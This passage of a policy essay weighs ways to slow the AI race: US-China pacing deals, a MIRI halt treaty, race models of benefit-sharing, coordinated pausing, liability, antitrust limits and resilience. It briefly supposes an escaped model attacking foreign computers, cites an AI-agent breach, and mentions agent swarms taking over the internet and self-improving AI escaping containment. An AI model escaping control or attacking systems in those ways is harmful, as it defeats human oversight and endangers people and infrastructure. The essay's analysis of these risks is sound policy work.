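A negotiated slowdown would be safer than relying on sabotage, but each government would have to prefer it to racing. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to win an agreement under which both countries pace their AI development. The obvious way for the United States to carry out such a threat is to limit trade in chips and rented computing.

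The details of the slowdown would matter a great deal to China. Suppose China is three months behind the United States at full speed. If both countries slow to a quarter of that speed, the American lead in capability stays the same, but China needs a year to reach the point where the United States is now. A common ceiling on capability would be more attractive to China, because it would let China catch up.

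The threat of tighter chip controls also has to be conditional. If the United States tightens them whatever China does, China gains nothing by slowing down. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials kept chip controls out of the talks when they proposed the system on 20 September. That may have made the system easier to agree on, but it left their most valuable leverage unused. The threat will also weaken as China learns to make better chips.

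MIRI wants to go much further. Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty that would create a coalition led by the United States and China to stop the development of superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. It would restrict dangerous research as well as large training runs, while letting people keep using today's safe applications. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

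A halt would cost the leading American companies the most in expected profits. It would also leave the United States with better existing models, though this would matter less to China if neither country could go on to develop superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban, and each side would suspect the other of working in secret. MIRI's draft agreement addresses the suspicion with detailed monitoring, but armed forces would still want the banned capabilities.

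Governments could also make second place easier to accept by agreeing in advance to share the benefits of advanced AI. In terms of the 2013 race model, this would reduce the gap between winning and losing. Suppose two developers promise that the winner will give the loser a share t of its gains. The winner keeps 1 − t and the loser receives 1 − e + t, where e is enmity. The follower then cuts safety to overtake the leader only if

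(s − D)(1 − t) > s(1 − e + t),

where s is the leader's safety level and D is its lead. As long as e is greater than 2t, the leader can choose a safety level of up to D(1 − t)/(e − 2t) and still win, subject to the usual maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 70 percent if the winner shares nothing. It falls to 60 percent if the winner gives up a fifth of its gains, and to 10 percent if it gives up two-fifths. But if both sides think there is an even chance that the winner will keep its promise, a promise of two-fifths is worth no more than a guaranteed fifth, and the chance of disaster is again 60 percent.

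No court could make a state that won the race to superintelligence keep its promises. Other states could ask in advance for something the winner couldn't easily take back, such as chips on their own soil, but they could use those chips to race. Money also wouldn't reassure a government that fears military domination, so a deal would have to limit how the winner could use its AI.

| Route | Who gains | Who could defect | States outside |
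|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened throttling in return for mutual pacing | Both countries gain time for safety work, and China avoids tighter limits | China could train in secret, and the United States could keep the limits after China slows down | Their data centres could help either side cheat, so both would press them to join |
| A halt led by the US and China | Everyone, if the danger is as great as MIRI believes | Any member with hidden chips or secret research | The coalition would keep AI chips from them and could act against a dangerous project |
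| Shared benefits | The loser directly, and others if the race becomes safer | The winner, once it no longer needs anyone's help | They could receive a share but would have little power to demand it |

The routes are compatible. For example, chip controls could lead China to negotiate, and a promised share of the benefits could give it a reason to stay in the deal. Countries outside the deal would matter more as training became cheaper, because more of them could host a dangerous project.

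### What Trump and Xi have agreed

So far the United States and China have agreed to talk about the risks of AI but not to slow its development. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

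The United States and China used different names for the subject. The White House said both sides would use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese State Council's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The difference is harmless in a news release, but it could cause trouble if the two sides had to agree on which systems a rule covers.

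The Trump-Xi summit did not change American policy on AI development. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said there were "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Trump planned to leave regulation as it was, while Xi called for AI to stay "under human control". China's government was more positive about the dialogue, calling it an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*).

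The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an escaped American model attacked Chinese computers, for instance, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to disclose. Nearly two months later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

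A government also can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. OpenAI took more than seven weeks to connect the early signs with the Hugging Face breach, and no federal law required it to report those signs. The channel would work better if companies in both countries had to report such incidents to their own governments within days.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The plans included no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026)).

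Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. This goes beyond a 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement could reduce the danger of an accidental war, but it does not limit how quickly companies develop AI. Neither side could easily check whether the other was complying.

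BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety. AsiaOne's fuller account of Bessent's remarks mentions human involvement and unspecified "other safeguards", but no limits on training. In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

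Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a warm meeting between the two leaders, with hand-holding and a brief hug. They did not settle the dispute over the new chip restrictions, which had become public only three days earlier. The two sides have extended their trade truce until 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

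### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a wider agreement, called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reports in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants international principles to come before a dedicated British AI law.

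The compact is still a proposal, and American support is doubtful. On 19 November, eleven days before Burnham's announcement, Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The G20 normally works by consensus, so the United States could block a joint text or insist on a weak one.

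Britain's outline doesn't include a limit on training, which may make it easier for Washington to accept. Its plans for disclosure and independent checks could still ease the security dilemma, provided other governments can see the results. The G20 also includes countries such as India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, which are not part of the talks between Trump and Xi but could host large data centres or buy dangerous models.

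## Measures to reduce racing between companies

Companies and their home governments can make racing less attractive without waiting for a global agreement. In the race models, a company's speed depends on five factors, any of which a measure can change: the prize for winning, the front-runner's lead, the number of competitors, the dangers of haste, and how far each company trusts the others to hold back.

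| What it changes | Example | Who has to act | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prize | The winner shares its profits | Companies in advance, and courts later | The winner breaks its promise |
| The number of racers | A company that is behind helps the leader | The company that is behind | It decides for itself whether the conditions apply |
| The cost of haste | Liability, insurance or a tax on computing | Lawmakers and courts | No company can pay for a catastrophe |
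| Trust | Joint pauses, with outside evaluators | Companies and auditors | Companies choose lenient auditors |
| The lead | A legal speed limit, which makes a lead last longer | Lawmakers | Nobody agrees on how to measure speed |

### Sharing the winnings

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* examines a pledge by AI developers to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. In the paper's model, companies often benefit from making the pledge, and they make it more often when the race is more dangerous.

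It matters who gets the money. Suppose that the winner in the 2013 race model gives a share w of its gains to charity. The follower then cuts safety to overtake the leader only if

(s − D)(1 − w) > s(1 − e),

where s is the leader's safety level, D its lead and e the enmity between them. As long as e is greater than w, the leader can choose a safety level of up to D(1 − w)/(e − w), with the usual maximum of 1.

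With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, giving away a fifth of the gains lowers the chance of disaster from 40 to 20 percent. With an enmity of 1, the chance stays at 70 percent, because a follower that considers losing as bad as a disaster will race for even a small reward. Giving the same fifth to the loser works better, removing the danger at an enmity of 0.5 and lowering the chance of disaster to 60 percent at an enmity of 1.

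American companies could promise in a contract to share profits, and a court could enforce it, whereas no court could enforce such a promise between rival states. But competitors that share profits look very much like a cartel. Sharing profits also does little to restrain a company that wants to win because it trusts nobody else with the technology.

### Helping a rival to finish

OpenAI promised in its Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* quotes the passage in full.

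The promise could help a great deal in a close race. Suppose the leader is 0.1 ahead of OpenAI and 0.4 ahead of the next developer, with an enmity of 0.8. If OpenAI keeps racing, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.125, and the chance of disaster is 87.5 percent. If OpenAI drops out, the leader only has to stay ahead of the developer in third place, so it can choose a safety level of 0.5, which lowers the chance of disaster to 50 percent.

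However, OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was close enough and careful enough. A company that has raised tens of billions of dollars from investors would have strong reasons to decide that the rival was not. The promise also binds only OpenAI, so it has no effect if OpenAI is in front.

### Making haste expensive

A company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to be careful, but it can't lose more than it owns. Suppose that rushing a release creates a 0.1 percent chance of $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion. A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most that much, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion, and it would rush the release if doing so earned $2 billion.

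Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, suggested a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a small harm that could have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the larger danger.

The Hugging Face breach is the kind of case he means. It caused little economic damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a court decided that equally careless tests had a 1 percent chance of causing a $300 billion loss, it could add $3 billion to the award. The weakness is that judges would have to estimate risks that experts disagree about.

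Lawmakers could also require developers to carry insurance. An insurer would have its own money at stake, so it would want to inspect a developer's precautions and charge careless companies more. But insurers set prices from past accidents, and frontier AI has had few. Insurers would probably refuse to cover the worst cases. American law has required nuclear plant operators to carry insurance since 1957, but it also limits their liability for very large accidents.

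A government could tax computing. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers that divide their spending between performance and safety. In the model, when developers are alike, the tax makes them safer only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does. If safety grows faster, the tax makes them less safe. It isn't clear which is true of frontier AI, and the answer could change as safety researchers use more computing.

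Subsidies for particular companies have a similar problem. Jensen and colleagues found that helping a much more careful developer usually lowers the risk, but helping one that is only slightly more careful often raises it. A government would therefore have to judge accurately how careful each company was, even though every applicant would claim to be careful. Funding safety research that every developer can use seems less risky, although laboratories in Gan's model respond to better safety methods by racing somewhat faster.

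### Joint pauses after a dangerous test

Most current proposals for a joint pause resemble the one in *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), a five-step plan for what developers should do if a test reveals that a model has a dangerous ability.

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and pauses work on similar models.
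3. Other developers learn of the result and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, studies why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when certain safety thresholds are met.

The third step makes this a measure against racing. A company with a two-month lead that pauses alone for three months comes back a month behind. If the other companies also pause, it keeps its lead, so it has less reason to hide a bad result.

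Besides pausing training, developers would stop releasing similar models, restrict access to those already on sale and stop publishing related research. They could not release open weights for frontier models, because nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to get AI developers to pause together when one company's model fails a test. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or sign an agreement to pause. They could all hire the same auditor, which would warn the others when one company's model failed. Or lawmakers could make testing and pausing compulsory.

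Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that laboratories should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Deciding what counts as sufficiently dangerous is the hard part, and they leave that open. They want a high threshold because a pause is so disruptive, but a threshold that is too high would miss dangerous models.

False alarms would be expensive, because each one would stop the whole industry. If developers tested 20 new models a year and each harmless model had a 2 percent chance of failing, the chance of at least one false alarm in any given year would be 33 percent. Companies would soon press for easier tests.

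Laboratories might also look for more lenient auditors. *Response to Coordinated Pausing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a single shared auditor is unlikely to last without a law requiring it. Auditing is profitable, so new firms would enter the market, and a laboratory could choose one respectable enough to satisfy the public but willing to let the laboratory influence the verdict.

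OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training in the summer of 2026 after their own failures. Had the 2023 plan been in effect, every developer with a similar model would have stopped when OpenAI reported the breach in July.

### Limits set by law

A law could apply to every domestic developer, so no company would have to trust another's promise. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed regulating frontier AI somewhat as the American government regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a model's release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas.

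This would make it less profitable to rush a dangerous model to market. Like the 30-day review before release, it would do less to slow a race between companies developing unreleased models.

In November, Amodei went further in his second essay on pacing, adding speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems design their own successors without people. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable.

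A speed limit on AI development, like a slowdown agreed between countries, makes a lead last longer without widening the gap in capability. The leading company can use the extra time for testing without being overtaken.

In 2026 the AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan used, proposed a stricter regime based on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have long required them for nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs. Their main advantage is that the developer has to show that its next step is safe, whereas under many other rules the regulator has to show that it is dangerous. But a safety case can be persuasive and still be wrong, especially if only the developer fully understands the model.

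A regulator would also have to decide how much risk to allow. If it let each company run a 1 percent risk of catastrophe a year, and five companies used their full allowance for five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 22 percent (1 − 0.99^25). Limiting the industry's total risk and dividing it among the companies would be safer. But each company would then have a reason to want fewer competitors, because its share would grow. Both kinds of limit also depend on measuring the risk, and nobody can yet measure a 1 percent risk of catastrophe with any confidence.

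Speed is only slightly easier to measure than risk. A regulator could measure computing power, track scores on standard tests or estimate how much research AI agents do. A company could get around a limit on computing power by finding better algorithms, and a limit on test scores by holding back its best results.

### From a petition to shared data

In June 2026 Anthropic published an essay about AI that could design its own successor. Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the company ended the essay by raising the possibility of a pause that developers would coordinate and verify.

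On 28 July, staff at several companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces in full. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They explained that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

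*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). They included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Of the total, 267 signed anonymously. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic less than two months later.

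Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, though OpenAI spoke of a need to slow down only "at some point in the future". One observer quoted by Mowshowitz used LinkedIn staff numbers to estimate that about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google DeepMind. The letter is therefore evidence of strong concern among senior researchers, but not of what most employees think.

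In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that the signatories he had spoken to wanted to be able to slow down later but did not want a pause. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter badly understated the danger, and objected in particular to the idea that security measures could contain a self-improving superintelligent AI.

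On 3 September, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on AI companies to start work at once on a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They wanted the companies to negotiate it together and let third parties verify it. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

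Amodei published the first of his two essays on pacing the following week. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments would not have to take strictly in order:

- each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress
- democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

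Anthropic committed unilaterally to the first step, which would give evaluators inside the company desks, badges and company laptops, and let them publish what they found. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. They matter for racing because rivals have little reason to believe a company's own account of how fast it is moving.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised within a day to do the same (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote. Elon Musk posted, "Dario is right." Altman also postponed OpenAI's stock market listing because of safety concerns, according to Martin in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. The delay may matter more than his statement, since it spares the company some pressure from new shareholders.

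By December, OpenAI and Anthropic were sharing data on how fast their models were improving. Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026) reports that the companies disagreed about how to measure this and when to slow down. Sharing data is still an improvement on issuing matching statements. According to the race models, it could help each company trust the other to hold back, or tempt one to speed up if the data shows a close race.

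### The antitrust problem

Companies that agree to slow down may be breaking the law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits. A promise not to train a better model for six months could easily count as such an agreement.

Safety is a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 a professional society argued before the US Supreme Court that it had forbidden engineers to compete on price because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court replied, in effect, that Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

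Some forms of cooperation are riskier than others. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, an earlier paper by Felstead, lists forms that range from reporting incidents to one another to pooling computers for safety tests. Many of these don't limit what companies sell, but an agreed pause does. Exchanging commercially sensitive information can also be risky, and the data that OpenAI and Anthropic now share might qualify as sensitive, depending on how detailed it is.

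Amodei asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety. Altman welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He was right about measures a company takes alone, such as admitting evaluators or delaying its own model, but his answer doesn't help a company that will slow down only if its rivals do.

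On 18 September, less than a week after Altman's post, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow AI development. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the consumers based their complaint on the companies' public statements. They claim that a slowdown could harm people who pay for chatbots (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

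The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. Companies can respond to the same danger in similar ways without having agreed to anything, and Altman's specific promise concerned evaluators, not speed. But even a weak lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from meeting with one another.

The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Law360 describes the exemption they wanted as broad, whereas Amodei had called for a narrow one. The difference matters because permission to discuss dangerous test results is much easier to justify than permission to decide together when to release new products.

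Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Anthropic had already asked for such guidance in 2024, the same year the US antitrust agencies withdrew their joint guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which had been in place since 2000.

Guidance would help with joint testing and incident reports, where the main obstacle is uncertainty. It would be less useful for a joint pause, because regulators can say that they don't intend to sue, but they can't stop private plaintiffs like the four consumers from doing so. Only Congress could give the companies reliable protection.

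Congress could also set the pace itself, so that the companies would not need to agree on one. American courts generally allow competitors to lobby together for a law, even one that limits competition. The July petition is therefore less legally risky than the framework the state legislators wanted, which the companies would have negotiated among themselves.

European competition law offers less help. Constantin points out that the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that it informally protects standards agreed between competitors only when they concern sustainability.

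### Who would gain from a slowdown

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Critics like him fear regulatory capture, in which an industry's leaders shape the rules in their own favour. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Amodei replies that the effect of regulation depends on its content.

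He answered more fully in a post reproduced by The Code, writing that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts smaller companies from its heaviest requirements. He also wants stricter tests for frontier models than for weaker ones.

This is a good answer to the worry about small companies, but it doesn't show that the leaders would treat one another fairly. A speed limit keeps companies in the same order, which suits whichever is in front, whereas a ceiling on capability would let the others catch up. A leader would give up much more by supporting a ceiling, so its support would be better evidence of its motives.

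In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition is making AI more dangerous and is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine. He objects that Anthropic is winning the race and should not be the one to set its speed. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026), a Google engineer who signed the July letter, insists that the other signatories he knows are sincere. He may well be right, but sincere people can still write rules that favour their employer. The best protection is for lawmakers to set the limits and independent evaluators to check them.

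Martin compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Critics say any company could slow down tomorrow, but in Martin's comparison none will without some assurance that the others won't take advantage. Share prices add to the pressure, and AI stocks fell in the week of the September statements.

This explains why a company might refuse a long pause, but the short delays of 2026 show that a leading company can give up some time. In Gan's model, a company that slows down alone still achieves part of the safety gain from a common rule, so waiting for everyone else is hard to defend on safety grounds.

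### What a delay would cost

Slower progress would also delay the benefits of AI. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a fifth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to about 12 million more deaths. That is 0.15 percent of the world's population, so the delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than 0.15 percentage points.

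Amodei expects an extra year or two to reduce the risk by far more than that, but this depends on using the time well. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones available then. A slowdown that produced no safety research would lead to the same number of deaths with little benefit.

The delay might also do less harm than this suggests. Useful AI models already exist, and hospitals, laboratories and regulators are still learning to use them. Amodei himself expects new treatments to overwhelm drug regulators unless the regulators reform. If approval takes seven or eight years, as he says it typically does, faster approval could save more lives than a slightly better model.

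### Preparing for dangerous AI instead

Some researchers think society's ability to adapt deserves more attention than how fast frontier AI advances. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how soon its effects arrive will depend more on how slowly people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. They call for institutional reform and consider resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks.

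Resilience has a big advantage over pacing because it doesn't depend on what competitors do. A country is safer if it repairs its software, watches for new diseases and can keep essential services running without computers, even if nobody else slows down. These measures also help protect it from a rogue actor who would ignore any agreement. Fixing a hospital's network doesn't require an antitrust waiver, and a government can't easily use that work to punish a company it dislikes.

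Resilience to AI attacks may also reduce racing, though only indirectly. A state that can withstand an AI attack has less to fear from coming second. In the 2013 model's terms, its enmity is lower, so a leader under pressure from it can take more precautions.

The case for relying on resilience is weakest if AI begins to improve itself quickly. Kapoor and colleagues take automated AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. If it does, an AI system might find new weaknesses faster than people could repair the old ones, and slow institutions would themselves be a danger.

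Defenders also need time to prepare. The best open-weight models are six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, so companies that let defenders use a new model early give them about that long to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model with the same abilities. Slower frontier development would lengthen that period if the developers of open-weight models slowed down as well.
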